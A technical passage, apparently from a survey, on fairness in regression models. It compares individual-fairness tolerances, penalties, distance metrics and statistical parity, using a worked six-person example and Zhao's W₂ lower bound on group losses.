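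Auditors can also combine scores of individual unfairness by group. In *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?*, Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) adapt these scores to measure how harm is distributed among subgroups. The evidence for each person remains available, which could help someone challenge a decision.

### Fixing the tolerance

The choice of tolerance can change how much fairer one model looks than another. Zhao and Ng compared several methods on the Adult income data. At a tolerance of 0.005, 19% of people had scores above the tolerance under a method called SenSeI, compared with 18% under the main version of Zhao and Ng's own method. At a tolerance of 0.001, the shares were 48% and 33%.

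Ding, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?*, describe a related problem that they call threshold confounding. Neural networks convert each input into an internal representation, and some audits derive the tolerance δ from the distances between these representations. A network that spreads its representations further apart gets a looser tolerance. Suppose two networks each give the same two people predictions 0.15 apart. If the first network's representations imply a tolerance of 0.10 and the second's imply 0.20, the first network fails the audit and the second passes.

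The remedy is to choose δ once, from a reference set of validation data, and apply it to every model with the same procedure for sampling pairs. Ding and colleagues then report the violation rate and the average excess, E[max(0, gap − δ)], which distinguishes slight violations from severe ones. On their clinical datasets, some methods with no fairness constraint had a lower average excess under the fixed δ than their proposed fairness method.

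Their setting differs from ordinary regression because the networks they study perform several tasks at once, and each gap is between one example's score on one task and another example's score on a different task. The audit draws these examples at random rather than selecting similar ones, so its scores do not directly measure individual fairness as Dwork and colleagues defined it. The argument for a common tolerance still applies to single-task regression. For example, the developer of a model that predicts grades might set δ to the smallest difference in predictions that would change an admissions decision.

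### The penalties of Berk and colleagues

Berk and colleagues compare only pairs with one person i from group 1 and one person j from group 2. Each pair has a weight s(yᵢ, yⱼ) that falls as the difference between the two outcomes grows. They write this weight as d, although it measures similarity rather than distance. For numerical outcomes, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, the weight is exp(−(yᵢ − yⱼ)²). It equals 1 for equal outcomes, 0.37 for outcomes one standard deviation apart and 0.02 for outcomes two standard deviations apart.

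With n₁ and n₂ people in the two groups, the individual and group penalties are

individual = (1/(n₁n₂)) Σ s(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))²

group = [(1/(n₁n₂)) Σ s(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))]²

where the sums run over all pairs across the groups. The individual penalty squares each difference before adding, so nothing cancels. The group penalty adds first and squares the total. If s were the same for every pair, the group penalty would be proportional to the squared gap between the groups' average predictions.

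The hybrid penalty is for yes/no outcomes and allows cancellation only among people with the same outcome:

hybrid = [(1/(n₁⁺n₂⁺)) Σ⁺ s(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))]² + [(1/(n₁⁻n₂⁻)) Σ⁻ s(yᵢ, yⱼ) × (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))]²

Here Σ⁺ is the sum over pairs in which both outcomes are yes, and n₁⁺ and n₂⁺ are the numbers of people in groups 1 and 2 with that outcome. A superscript minus marks the same quantities for no. For these data, f(x) is the linear score that logistic regression converts into a probability, and s is 1 if the two outcomes match and 0 otherwise.

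Suppose each of two groups has one person whose outcome is yes and one whose outcome is no. The model scores the person from group 1 higher by 1 than the person from group 2 when both outcomes are yes, and lower by 1 when both are no. The individual penalty is (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, the group penalty is zero because the two differences cancel, and the hybrid penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. The penalties have different scales, so the same penalty weight has a different effect with each.

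The penalties proposed by Berk and colleagues treat people as similar when their outcomes are close, while Dwork and colleagues compare people by their similarity for the task. For example, two students with identical records may end up with grades of 2.0 and 3.5. A task-relevant distance would place them together, but the penalties treat them as barely comparable. The penalties also treat two students with very different records as fully similar if they have the same final grade. Any bias in the recorded outcomes therefore affects which people the penalties treat as alike.

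A model that predicts the same number for everyone has a penalty of zero under all three formulas, while a model that predicts numerical outcomes perfectly usually has a nonzero penalty. For example, two people whose outcomes are one standard deviation apart add 0.37 to the sum in the individual penalty even if the model predicts both exactly. A large enough weight on the penalty therefore pushes the model towards a constant prediction and makes it less accurate. A later section covers the size of this trade-off in the paper's experiments.

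### Enforcement by constraint

Dwork and colleagues minimise the expected loss subject to one constraint for every pair of people. For their classifiers this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. With squared error, the regression version is a quadratic program that chooses predictions p₁, …, pₙ to minimise Σ(yᵢ − pᵢ)² subject to |pᵢ − pⱼ| ≤ K·d(xᵢ, xⱼ) for every pair. Communities and Crime, in which each record is a community, would require about two million constraints, and the Law School data about 200 million.

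The solution covers only the people in the program. Dwork and colleagues mention extending it to others as an additional challenge. For numerical predictions, a standard formula gives a new person x the value

f(x) = the smallest value over i of pᵢ + K·d(x, xᵢ).

This extension satisfies the Lipschitz condition everywhere if d obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance between any two people is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third person.

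A developer can also start from an existing model. *The First-Order Oracle Complexity of Lipschitz Convex Optimization in Nondual Settings* (2026) describes the task of finding the Lipschitz score whose largest deviation from a baseline score, such as a salary or credit score, is as small as possible. If all scores can move freely, the smallest achievable deviation is half the largest amount by which the gap between two baseline scores exceeds its limit. Suppose a model predicts grades of 3.4 and 2.9 for two students whose predictions may differ by at most 0.1. The gap of 0.5 is 0.4 too large, so each prediction moves by 0.2, to 3.2 and 3.1.

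### Enforcement by penalty and by smoothing

Adding a penalty to the training loss avoids the long list of constraints, but it does not guarantee that any particular pair complies. *SenSeI* (2020) argues that Lipschitz restrictions are hard to enforce computationally and replaces them with a condition on averages. The condition covers every way of pairing each person with a comparison input that keeps the average distance within ε. The model passes if the largest average difference in predictions across these pairings is at most δ. The training penalty is the largest such difference that can be found. Averaging makes the condition easier to handle, but it allows a model to treat a few people very differently from their neighbours if it treats most people and their neighbours alike.

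Penalties also need a suitable weight. Ding and colleagues report that a fixed weight can have no effect at one stage of training and dominate at another. Their method adjusts the weight according to how many pairs currently violate the condition.

Smoothing applies a penalty over a similarity graph, in which each person is a node and links connect similar people. The standard version, called a graph Laplacian penalty, adds λ Σ Wᵢⱼ (f(xᵢ) − f(xⱼ))² to the loss, where the sum runs over linked pairs and the weight Wᵢⱼ is larger for more similar people. Developers can use it during training or, as Petersen and colleagues did in 2021, to adjust the predictions of a finished model.

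The two students have predictions of 3.4 and 2.9 and are joined by a link of weight 1. With a squared penalty on changes to the original predictions, smoothing divides the gap between them by 1 + 2λ. With λ = 2, the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the predictions again become 3.2 and 3.1. Unlike a constraint, smoothing would also have narrowed a gap already within the limit.

Zhao and Ng penalise the difference between each prediction and its neighbourhood average instead. For regression they minimise

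(1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ (1/n) Σ (f(xᵢ) − neighbourhood average for i)².

They tested it on datasets including salaries and medical insurance charges. The standard Laplacian penalty sometimes reached lower violation rates, but often lost more accuracy, especially in regression. Their violation rates use the same neighbourhood average as their penalty, which favours their method. The average difference between neighbours, a measure independent of the penalty, also fell as they increased λ.

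### One pair under two distances

All of these methods take d as given, and whether a pair's predictions count as fair can depend entirely on it. Fleisher describes two college applicants from the same high school with similar grades and test scores, one of whom comes from a less wealthy family. A model trained on past admissions gives the wealthier applicant a score of 0.9 and the other 0.7.

If the distance ignores wealth, the applicants are 0.01 apart. Now suppose that their families' wealth ranks, on a scale from 0 to 1, differ by 0.4, and that a second distance adds half of this difference. With K = 1, the two distances give opposite results:

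| Distance | d | Largest allowed gap | Actual gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores wealth | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.20 | unfair |
| Counts wealth | 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.20 | fair |

The result changes when the weight on wealth reaches 0.475. No one can determine the right weight from the data. Wealth seems irrelevant to whether someone deserves admission, but it would be highly relevant if the score predicted how much financial aid a student needed. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness cannot define fairness, because someone has to judge which differences are fair to consider before anyone can calculate d. He still regards individual fairness as a useful tool alongside others.

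### Who sets the distance

Dwork and colleagues want the distance to be public and open to continual revision. They point out that institutions already use distances of this kind, such as credit scores for loans and combinations of grades and test scores for college admissions. The same distance can serve different goals. For example, two lenders can share a measure of creditworthiness while one seeks customers with high scores and the other customers with low ones.

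Simple formulas for comparing people often miss the similarity that matters. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) gives the example of a young obese person and an old fit person, who have quite different data but may have a similar risk of stroke. The model's features may also leave out the relevant facts, but an auditor who has those facts can still use them to check the model.

Many experiments use the Euclidean distance between feature vectors, as Pérez-Peralta and colleagues do for simplicity. Recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars makes it dominate this distance, unless the researcher rescales the features. Adding features also increases the distance between people. If the features are independent and rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, two random people are typically about 2 apart with two features and about 14 apart with 100. The same K therefore lets their predictions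 differ much more with 100 features, even if most of the added features are irrelevant.

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, surveyed members of the public to help decide which features to include in the distance for recidivism scores. They showed 14 pairs of real Maryland defendants with similar criminal histories to 234 participants in the US. In each pair, a model had rated one defendant low risk and the other high risk, and participants judged whether the difference was fair. Some saw only the criminal histories, while others also saw race, sex or age. If a distance is good, people should object when two defendants who are similar under it get different ratings, so each answer of "fair" counts against that distance.

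Participants answered "fair" 54.0% of the time with criminal history alone, 55.9% with race added, 54.2% with sex and 58.5% with age. None of the differences was statistically significant, but Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the distance should include age and sex and exclude race. The ratings alone do not support treating race differently from age and sex. The case for including age also draws on participants' written reasons and on US law, under which courts scrutinise distinctions by age less closely than distinctions by race or sex. The 54.0% is itself a problem, because participants usually accepted different ratings for defendants who were similar under the basic distance.

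Nguyen and colleagues report that no US statute or regulation yet implements the technical criterion of individual fairness, though judges' readings of the Constitution support the general idea.

### Learning a distance from judgements

Researchers have also tried to learn d from people's answers. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions of the form "is person i more similar to j or to k?", which experts tend to find easier than putting a number on similarity. Earlier work by Ilvento also used such questions, but required error-free answers and a few numerical distances. Other methods ask an expert to identify unfair decisions. Jung and colleagues ask whether one person should be treated better than another, and do without a distance.

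Olson and colleagues learn a Mahalanobis distance,

d(x, x′) = √((x − x′)ᵀ M (x − x′)),

where the matrix M sets how much each feature, and each combination of features, matters. If M is diagonal, this is a Euclidean distance with a separate weight for each feature. The method assumes that experts make random mistakes, more often when the two distances are close. If the squared distances from i to j and from i to k are 1 and 3, an expert picks j with probability e³/(e¹ + e³), or 88%. The algorithm computes a rough first estimate of M and then improves it step by step to make the observed answers more probable.

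In simulations, the estimates came close to the true M. Olson and colleagues also trained models to be fair under the learned distance and tested them under the true one, using the ratio of losses on similar inputs. The results differed by less than 1% on all five datasets. This is weak evidence for the learned distance, because every ratio was between 0.996 and 1.007, and a model whose loss hardly changes between similar inputs would have a ratio of about 1 under almost any distance.

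In these experiments, the researchers generated a random M for each dataset and simulated the answers rather than asking people. They included each possible question with probability one half, which comes to about 840,000 answers for 120 people by the paper's definition of a question. The method would need to work with far fewer answers before a panel of doctors or admissions officers could use it.

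### How a biased feature passes through the distance

Fleisher also warns that human judges of similarity have systematic, often unconscious biases, which collecting more judgments does not average out. If most experts see a white and a Black applicant with equal records as less alike than two white applicants, the algorithm will learn that race matters, and the resulting distance will allow the white and Black applicants to be treated differently. Fleisher adds that some values may have no common scale. If admissions officers cannot say how much musical talent offsets a given difference in grades, no single number can represent the similarity of two applicants.

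A biased measurement can have a similar effect even when no expert is involved. Suppose a test understates the ability of everyone in group b by 10 points, d is the difference in recorded scores, and K is 0.02. If a student from group a scores 160, an equally able student from group b scores 150. The distance between them is 10, so the Lipschitz condition allows the model to predict grades up to 0.2 apart, even though such a gap would be unfair. A student from group a who also scored 150 is less able than the student from group b, but the distance between them is zero. The condition therefore requires equal predictions for these two students, which prevents the model from correcting for the test's bias.

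Leaving the protected attribute out of d does not solve this, because the bias is in the test score. Other features can cause the same problem. If d includes neighbourhood and the city is segregated, people of different races will tend to be far apart under d, and a lender can offer them different terms without violating the condition.

Dwork and colleagues suggest adjusting the distance so that, in the test example, a student from group b with a recorded 150 would count as similar to a student from group a with 160. They compare this to some colleges' practice of adding points to disadvantaged applicants' test scores. For a larger set of features, they propose using data to learn distances within one group, then using human knowledge to match each member of the other group to a comparable person in the first. Both approaches require someone to know how large the bias is, which no one can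 determine from the recorded features alone.

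## Six people and four models that separate the criteria

A population of six people is small enough to compute all three criteria by hand. The three people in group A have test scores of 2, 4 and 6, and the three in group B have 4, 6 and 8. Each person's outcome equals their score, and the distance d between two people is the difference between their scores. The six are the whole population, so the figures below have no sampling error.

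### The four models

The four models are:

- the score model, which predicts each person's score
- the shift model, which adds 1 to the score in group A and subtracts 1 in group B
- the constant model, which predicts 5 for everyone
- the reordering model, which turns scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8 into predictions of 5, 4, 6 and 5

| Model | Predictions in A | Predictions in B | Loss of A | Loss of B | Mean gap | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Smallest K |
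|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2, 4, 6 | 4, 6, 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shift | 3, 5, 7 | 3, 5, 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Constant | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 11/3 | 11/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reordering | 5, 4, 6 | 4, 6, 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The score model makes no errors, so it meets bounded group loss at any ζ. Its predictions differ by exactly as much as the scores, so K = 1. It fails statistical parity because the average prediction is 4 in group A and 6 in group B. A third of group A has a prediction of 2 or less, compared with nobody in group B, and no other cut-off gives a larger difference. If each group is compared with the whole population instead, as in the constraint of Agarwal and colleagues, the largest difference is 1/6.

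The shift model is the barycentre correction of Chzhen and colleagues applied to these six people. It pairs members of the two groups by rank (2 with 4, 4 with 6 and 6 with 8) and gives both people in each pair their average score. Every prediction is off by 1, so both losses are 1. But the person in group A with a score of 4 gets a 5, while the person in group B with the same score gets a 3. The distance between them is zero, so the model violates individual fairness for every finite K.

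The shift model can satisfy the weaker (ε, δ) version. People with equal scores get predictions at most 2 apart, and people whose scores differ by 2 get predictions at most 4 apart. The gap of 4 is between the prediction of 7 for a score of 6 in group A and the prediction of 3 for a score of 4 in group B. Xu and Strohmer show that δ need not exceed ε plus twice the largest change such a correction makes to any prediction. For the shift model that bound is ε + 2, which matches the gaps of 2 and 4. The model also satisfies the Lipschitz condition with K = 1 within each group, and Dwork and colleagues proposed roughly this within-group requirement as a fallback when parity conflicts with the full condition.

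The constant model has squared errors of 9, 1 and 1 in group A and 1, 1 and 9 in group B. It satisfies parity and has the lowest possible K, but it predicts the same value for everyone, so the user can't use its predictions to distinguish between people.

In the reordering model both groups receive a 4, a 5 and a 6, so parity holds. Only the predictions for the scores of 2 and 8 are wrong, each by 3, so each group's loss is 9/3 = 3. Neighbouring scores are 2 apart and their predictions differ by 1, 2 and 1, so K = 1. With ζ = 3, this model passes all three tests. It also ranks the person with a score of 2 above the people with a score of 4, and the person with a score of 8 below the people with a score of 6.

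Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, give a rule for building a group-blind model that satisfies parity without being constant, and it produces this model. The rule keeps the original prediction wherever a feature value is equally common in both groups, as scores of 4 and 6 are here. It splits the remaining values by the group in which they are more common, matches the two sets by rank and averages the matched predictions, which turns 2 and 8 into 5. They prove that the rule also equalises the groups' losses, measured against the best group-blind prediction. Their proof assumes continuous distributions, but the losses are also equal in this discrete example.

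Chzhen and Schreuder nevertheless advise against using the rule on real people. Like other group-blind corrections, it can lower the predictions of disadvantaged people whose features resemble the other group's. That can't happen among the six people, because a score of 2 occurs only in group A and a score of 8 only in group B.

### Which loss limits are compatible with parity

Under parity, both groups have the same average prediction, m. The average outcomes are 4 and 6, and a group's mean squared error is never less than the square of its average error. The two losses are therefore at least (m − 4)² and (m − 6)². If m is 5, both bounds equal 1, and moving m in either direction raises one of them. So no model can satisfy parity with both losses below 1. In the shift model, both losses are exactly 1. A general theorem in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* gives the same threshold.

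Adding individual fairness raises the threshold to 3. For any finite K, people with equal scores must receive equal predictions, so the prediction must be a function f of the score alone. Group A then receives f(2), f(4) and f(6), and group B receives f(4), f(6) and f(8). Both groups receive f(4) and f(6), so parity holds only if f(2) = f(8). That shared value must differ from either 2 or 8 by at least 3. At least one group therefore has a total squared error of at least 9 across its three members, and a loss of at least 3.

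Randomising the predictions doesn't help, because the people with scores of 2 and 8 would need the same distribution of predictions, and for any value drawn from it the two squared errors still add up to at least 18.

Keeping the correct predictions for 4 and 6 achieves the minimum. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, prove that with two groups the most accurate group-blind model under parity always does this, leaving predictions unchanged for feature values that are equally common in both groups.

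For limits from 1 up to 3, a model can satisfy both parity and the loss limit only by giving different predictions to some people with equal scores. The size of that difference can vary. A model that predicts 4, 5 and 6 for the lowest, middle and highest scorer in each group has a loss of 5/3 in both groups, and its predictions for people with equal scores differ by 1 instead of 2. The model still violates the Lipschitz condition, but the two people concerned may well care whether their predictions differ by 1 or 2.

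At ζ = 3 all three criteria can hold, with K = 1. A stricter K needs a looser limit. The best model keeps 5 for the scores of 2 and 8 and moves the predictions for 4 and 6 towards each other until they are 2K apart, which gives each group a loss of

3 + (2/3)(1 − K)² for K between 0 and 1.

With K = 0.5 the four predictions are 5, 4.5, 5.5 and 5, and the loss is about 3.17. With K = 0 the model is constant and the loss is 11/3.

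### The price of keeping people in order

Any non-constant model that satisfies parity and treats equal scores equally must give some higher score a lower prediction, as the reordering model does. Suppose that a higher score never gets a lower prediction, so f(2) ≤ f(4) ≤ f(6) ≤ f(8). Parity requires f(2) = f(8), so all four predictions are equal and the model is constant. The lowest limit a constant model can meet is 11/3.

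| Limit ζ | Parity and the loss limit | Also K = 1 | Also no reversed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 1 to below 3 | possible | impossible | impossible |
| 3 to below 11/3 | possible | possible | impossible |
| 11/3 or more | possible | possible | possible |

Each of the last two columns adds its requirements to those in the columns to its left. Without parity, the requirements don't conflict, because the score model meets every limit with K = 1 and preserves everyone's order.

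Loss of order is a known problem for group-blind models. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, simulated 2,000 job candidates whose past hiring had depended only on work experience. The women averaged about 5 years of experience and the men about 11, and the women tended to have longer hair. A group-blind classifier trained to bring the two groups' hiring rates together did so partly by using hair length. It rejected some short-haired women whom an ordinary classifier would have hired, and it accepted some long-haired men. This broke the principle that the better-qualified members of a group should be accepted first, which Lipton and colleagues call rational ordering. In the six-person example, the score both measures merit and, at the extremes, reveals the group.

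The shift model keeps the order within each group because it can use group membership directly. It doesn't keep the order across groups, since the person in group A with a score of 4 and the person in group B with a score of 6 both get a prediction of 5. In this example, a developer who wants both parity and a low loss has to choose between a model that gives unequal predictions for equal scores and one that ranks a score of 2 above a score of 4. Neither group loss nor the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance shows which of these problems a model has.

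### A half-sized shift

As a compromise, a developer could shift the predictions less, adding 0.5 in group A and subtracting 0.5 in group B. The predictions are then 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5 in group A and 3.5, 5.5 and 7.5 in group B. The mean gap falls from 2 to 1, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance stays at 1/3, because one member of group A and nobody in group B has a prediction at or below 2.5. Cut-offs of 5 and 7 still select the same people as under the score model.

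| Shift in each group | Loss of each group | Mean gap | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Gap between people with equal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With three people in each group, the distribution functions change in steps of 1/3, so the distance can't fall between 0 and 1/3. It drops only when the predictions coincide. Until then, the developer loses accuracy and treats equals unequally without improving this measure.

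Other measures are more sensitive to partial shifts. In *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, Chzhen and Schreuder (2020) define unfairness as the weighted average squared W₂ distance from the groups' predictions to their barycentre. A partial shift is the most accurate way to reduce it, as it is for W₂ itself. By their formula, removing half of the unfairness adds less than 9% of the error that exact parity would add. For the six people, this means a shift of about 0.29 in each group and a loss of about 0.09. The shift halves Chzhen and Schreuder's measure but leaves the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance unchanged.

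The two measures disagree sharply because the scores are bunched at a few values. Results that limit the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance using the Wasserstein distance, including one in the same paper, assume bounded densities. If each score were instead spread evenly from one point below it to one point above, group A would run from 1 to 7 and group B from 3 to 9. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would still start at 1/3, but a half-sized shift would cut it to 1/6.

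### Special features of the example

Outcomes here contain no noise, so a perfect model exists. If outcomes varied around the scores with a variance of 2 in both groups, every loss would rise by 2, and the thresholds of 1 and 3 would become 3 and 5. Noise in only one group would also change the best model. With a variance of 2 in group B alone, the lowest limit compatible with parity is 2.25, which requires a shift of 1.5 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

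The groups are also the same size. If group A had four times as many people as group B, with the same mix of scores, the thresholds would not change, because each depends only on what happens inside a group. But the most accurate model under parity would now add 0.4 in group A and subtract 1.6 in group B. The losses would be 0.16 and 2.56, with an average of 0.64. At ζ = 1 that model fails because group B's loss is too high, and the developer has to accept an average loss of 1 to protect the smaller group.

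A plain shift can produce parity only because the two groups' scores are equally spread. If group B's scores were 2, 6 and 10, its average would still be 6, but adding 1 in group A and subtracting 1 in group B would give 3, 5, 7 and 1, 5, 9. The means would match, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would be 1/3. Averaging by rank would give 2, 5 and 8 in both groups, and the lowest limit compatible with parity would rise from 1 to 5/3. Equal treatment of equal scores would still become possible at ζ = 3, but only with f(4) = f(10) = 7, and the jump from f(2) = 2 to f(4) = 7 would require K = 2.5. The reordering model's K of 1 therefore depends on the original scores.

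The lack of a finite K also depends on exact ties between the groups. If group B's scores were 4.1, 6.1 and 8.1, no one in group A would share a score with anyone in group B. The matching shift of 1.05 would then give predictions of 5.05 and 3.05 to two people whose scores differ by 0.1, so the smallest K for these six people would be 20. An auditor could record that finite K and miss the problem. Xu and Strohmer's result avoids this by requiring the condition to hold for people outside the data too. A new member of group A with a score of 4.1 would get 5.15, while the person in group B with the same score would get 3.05.

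## Why statistical parity and low group loss pull apart

For the six people, no model that satisfies parity could keep both groups' losses below 1. A similar limit applies whenever two groups' outcomes have different distributions, because accurate predictions must then differ between the groups, which violates parity. Han Zhao proved a general lower bound in *Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression*.

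### The lower bound and its proof

Let L_a and L_b be the losses of groups a and b, so that √L_a and √L_b are the groups' root mean squared errors. Under parity,

√L_a + √L_b ≥ W₂(outcomes in a, outcomes in b).

The proof starts from the triangle inequality. Moving from one distribution to another through two intermediate ones can't be shorter than moving directly:

W₂(outcomes in a, outcomes in b) ≤ W₂(outcomes in a, predictions in a) + W₂(predictions in a, predictions in b) + W₂(predictions in b, outcomes in b).

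Parity makes the middle distance zero. Each of the other two is at most its group's root mean squared error, because W₂ is the smallest root mean squared difference over all pairings of outcomes with predictions. Pairing each person's outcome with that person's own prediction is one such pairing, and for group a it gives √L_a. The distance for group b is likewise at most √L_b, and adding these two limits gives the bound.

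For the six people, the W₂ distance between the groups' outcomes is 2. The shift model has a root mean squared error of 1 in each group, so the errors add up to 2 and meet the bound exactly. They add up to about 3.5 for the reordering model and 3.8 for the constant model.

Zhao states the theorem for two groups and a group-blind model, with outcomes between −1 and 1 and bounded densities. The proof needs only two groups and finite variances, so the bound also covers group-aware models and small discrete datasets. The bound holds for any training method and any amount of data. With more than two groups, it applies to every pair, and the pair with the largest distance gives the tightest bound.

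If every group's loss is at most ζ, the left side is at most 2√ζ, so parity is impossible unless ζ is at least W₂²/4. Zhao also shows that under parity the two losses add up to at least half the squared difference between the average outcomes. This simpler bound can be zero even when parity rules out zero loss in both groups. For example, if the outcomes are 4 and 6 in one group and 2 and 8 in the other, the averages are equal, so the simpler bound is zero. But the W₂ distance is 2, so under parity at least one group must have a loss of 1 or more.

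### Total error and the price of parity

The theorem gives a lower bound on a fair model's total error, not on the error that parity adds. In one of Zhao's examples, a score s has the same distribution in both groups, and the outcome is s − 1 in one group and s + 1 in the other. Every group-blind model satisfies parity automatically, because s is its only input. Predicting s gives each group a loss of 1, which meets the bound exactly. But dropping the parity requirement would not reduce the loss of a group-blind model, because it cannot tell the groups apart.

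*Costs and Benefits of Fair Regression* concludes more generally that parity reduces accuracy less for a group-blind model than for a group-aware one. The proof does not establish this, because it compares a lower bound on the group-blind model's error with the exact error of the group-aware model. The six people are a counterexample, because both kinds of model can predict perfectly without parity, but under parity the lowest average loss is 1 for a group-aware model and 3 for a group-blind one.

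### Noisy outcomes and approximate parity

The bound still holds when outcomes are noisy, but it can be too low to matter. In *Communities and Crime*, the gap of 0.22 between the groups' average crime rates implies only that one group's loss is at least 0.22²/4 = 0.012. The ordinary random forest tested by Chzhen and colleagues had a higher overall loss than that, 0.020.

Zhao therefore proves a second version about excess error, meaning a group's root mean squared error minus the lowest that any model could achieve for that group. It also allows a W₂ distance of up to ε between the groups' predictions:

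excess error of a + excess error of b ≥ W₂(best predictions in a, best predictions in b) − 2(lowest error of a + lowest error of b) − ε.

The proof uses a longer chain of distances, from the best predictions in one group, through the outcomes and the model's predictions, to the best predictions in the other. Each extra step subtracts some noise from the bound. If the best predictions are 2 apart and the lowest root mean squared error is 0.5 in both groups, the right side is 2 − 2 − ε, so the result rules out nothing.

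With squared error, a chain that skips the outcomes gives a stronger result in terms of regret, which here is a group's loss minus its noise:

√(regret of a) + √(regret of b) ≥ W₂(best predictions in a, best predictions in b) − ε.

In the same example with exact parity, at least one group must have a regret of at least 1, and so a loss of at least 1.25. For *Communities and Crime*, this version implies that under parity at least one group's loss exceeds its noise by at least 0.012, however large the noise is.

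A developer can estimate the original bound before training a model, because it depends only on outcomes. Zhao's version for finite samples uses the W₁ distance between the groups' observed outcomes and subtracts a correction that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

### How low losses force predictions apart

The same triangle inequality gives a bound in the other direction. If every group's loss is at most ζ, then

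W₂(predictions in a, predictions in b) ≥ W₂(outcomes in a, outcomes in b) − 2√ζ.

If the groups have separate limits, √ζ_a + √ζ_b takes the place of 2√ζ. For outcomes that are 2 apart, the bound works out as follows:

| Limit ζ | Smallest possible W₂ between the groups' predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.04 | 1.6 |
| 0 | 2 |

Partial shifts of the six people's scores reach these values exactly.

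The distance between the groups' predictions can also exceed the distance between their outcomes by at most 2√ζ. A model with very low group losses therefore approximately reproduces the difference in outcomes. If two groups have the same distribution of outcomes, a loss limit of 0.04 keeps their predictions within a W₂ distance of 0.4. In that case, low group loss also helps with statistical parity, although the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the predictions can still be large.

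### The smaller group bears most of the loss

Suppose two groups' outcomes are equally spread, their averages are 2 apart, and a group-aware model could predict every outcome perfectly. The majority makes up 90% of the population. The barycentre solution, the most accurate one that satisfies parity, moves majority predictions by 0.2 and minority predictions by 1.8. The majority's loss is 0.2² = 0.04 and the minority's is 1.8² = 3.24, 81 times as high. The overall loss is only 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 0.36.

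| Population split | Loss of majority | Loss of minority | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 70/30 | 0.36 | 1.96 | 0.84 |
| 90/10 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| 99/1 | 0.0004 | 3.92 | 0.04 |

As the minority shrinks, the overall loss under parity falls, while the minority's own loss approaches 4, the squared distance between the groups. A developer who reports only the overall loss would miss the increase in the minority's loss. In the 90/10 case, the minority accounts for 90% of the total loss.

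Relaxing parity lowers both losses without changing their ratio. Under the W₂ rule of Wang and colleagues, a tolerance of 1 halves every shift, so the losses fall to 0.01 and 0.81.

Limiting group loss can move the shared distribution toward the minority. With ζ = 1, the only solution puts it halfway between the groups. Both group losses and the overall loss are then 1, and the overall loss is nearly three times the 0.36 without the limit. With ζ = 2, the minority's loss is 2, the majority's is 0.34 and the overall loss is 0.51. No solution satisfies both parity and the limit when ζ is below 1. When ζ is between 1 and 3.24, the limit lowers the minority's loss by ruling out the parity solution with the lowest overall loss.

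Training weights can have the same effect. Fallah and colleagues, who also use a 90% majority as an example, note that a designer might weight the groups by size, weight them equally, or choose something in between. In this section's example, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 under parity would give losses of 0.36 and 1.96.

Zhao recommends judging models by the balanced error rate, the unweighted average of the two groups' errors. The paper defines these as root mean squared errors, so the measure can't distinguish the solutions above. The barycentre's errors of 0.2 and 1.8 average to 1, and so do the midpoint's errors of 1 and 1. Averaging the mean squared errors instead gives 1.64 for the barycentre and 1 for the midpoint, which favours the more even result.

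### What a tighter loss limit does to parity

Tightening a loss limit doesn't always move a model away from parity. In the earlier example of a model that predicts one constant, lowering ζ from 0.64 to 0.25 moves the constant from 0.2 to 0.5. Everyone still gets the same prediction, so parity still holds. Because the groups' outcomes are 1 apart, no constant can meet a limit below 0.25, and only limits that low force a gap between the groups' predictions.

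The result changes when the model's input identifies the group. Let x and the outcome both be 0 for everyone in group A and 1 for everyone in group B, and let the model be f = w·x. Group A's loss is always zero, group B's is (1 − w)², and the groups' predictions are w apart. Suppose a penalty during training has held w at 0.5. Lowering the limit on group B's loss from 0.25 to 0 then forces w up to 1, which removes B's loss and doubles the gap in predictions from 0.5 to 1. Every reduction in B's root mean squared error widens the gap by the same amount. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the groups' predictions is 1 in both cases, so an auditor who used only that measure would see no change.

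A tighter limit can also improve parity. If everyone's outcome is 1 and a model predicts 1 for group A and 0.5 for group B, cutting B's loss to zero raises B's predictions to 1, the same as A's. In each case the limit moves a group's predictions towards that group's outcomes, and the effect on parity depends on the other group's predictions.

### The Law School experiment

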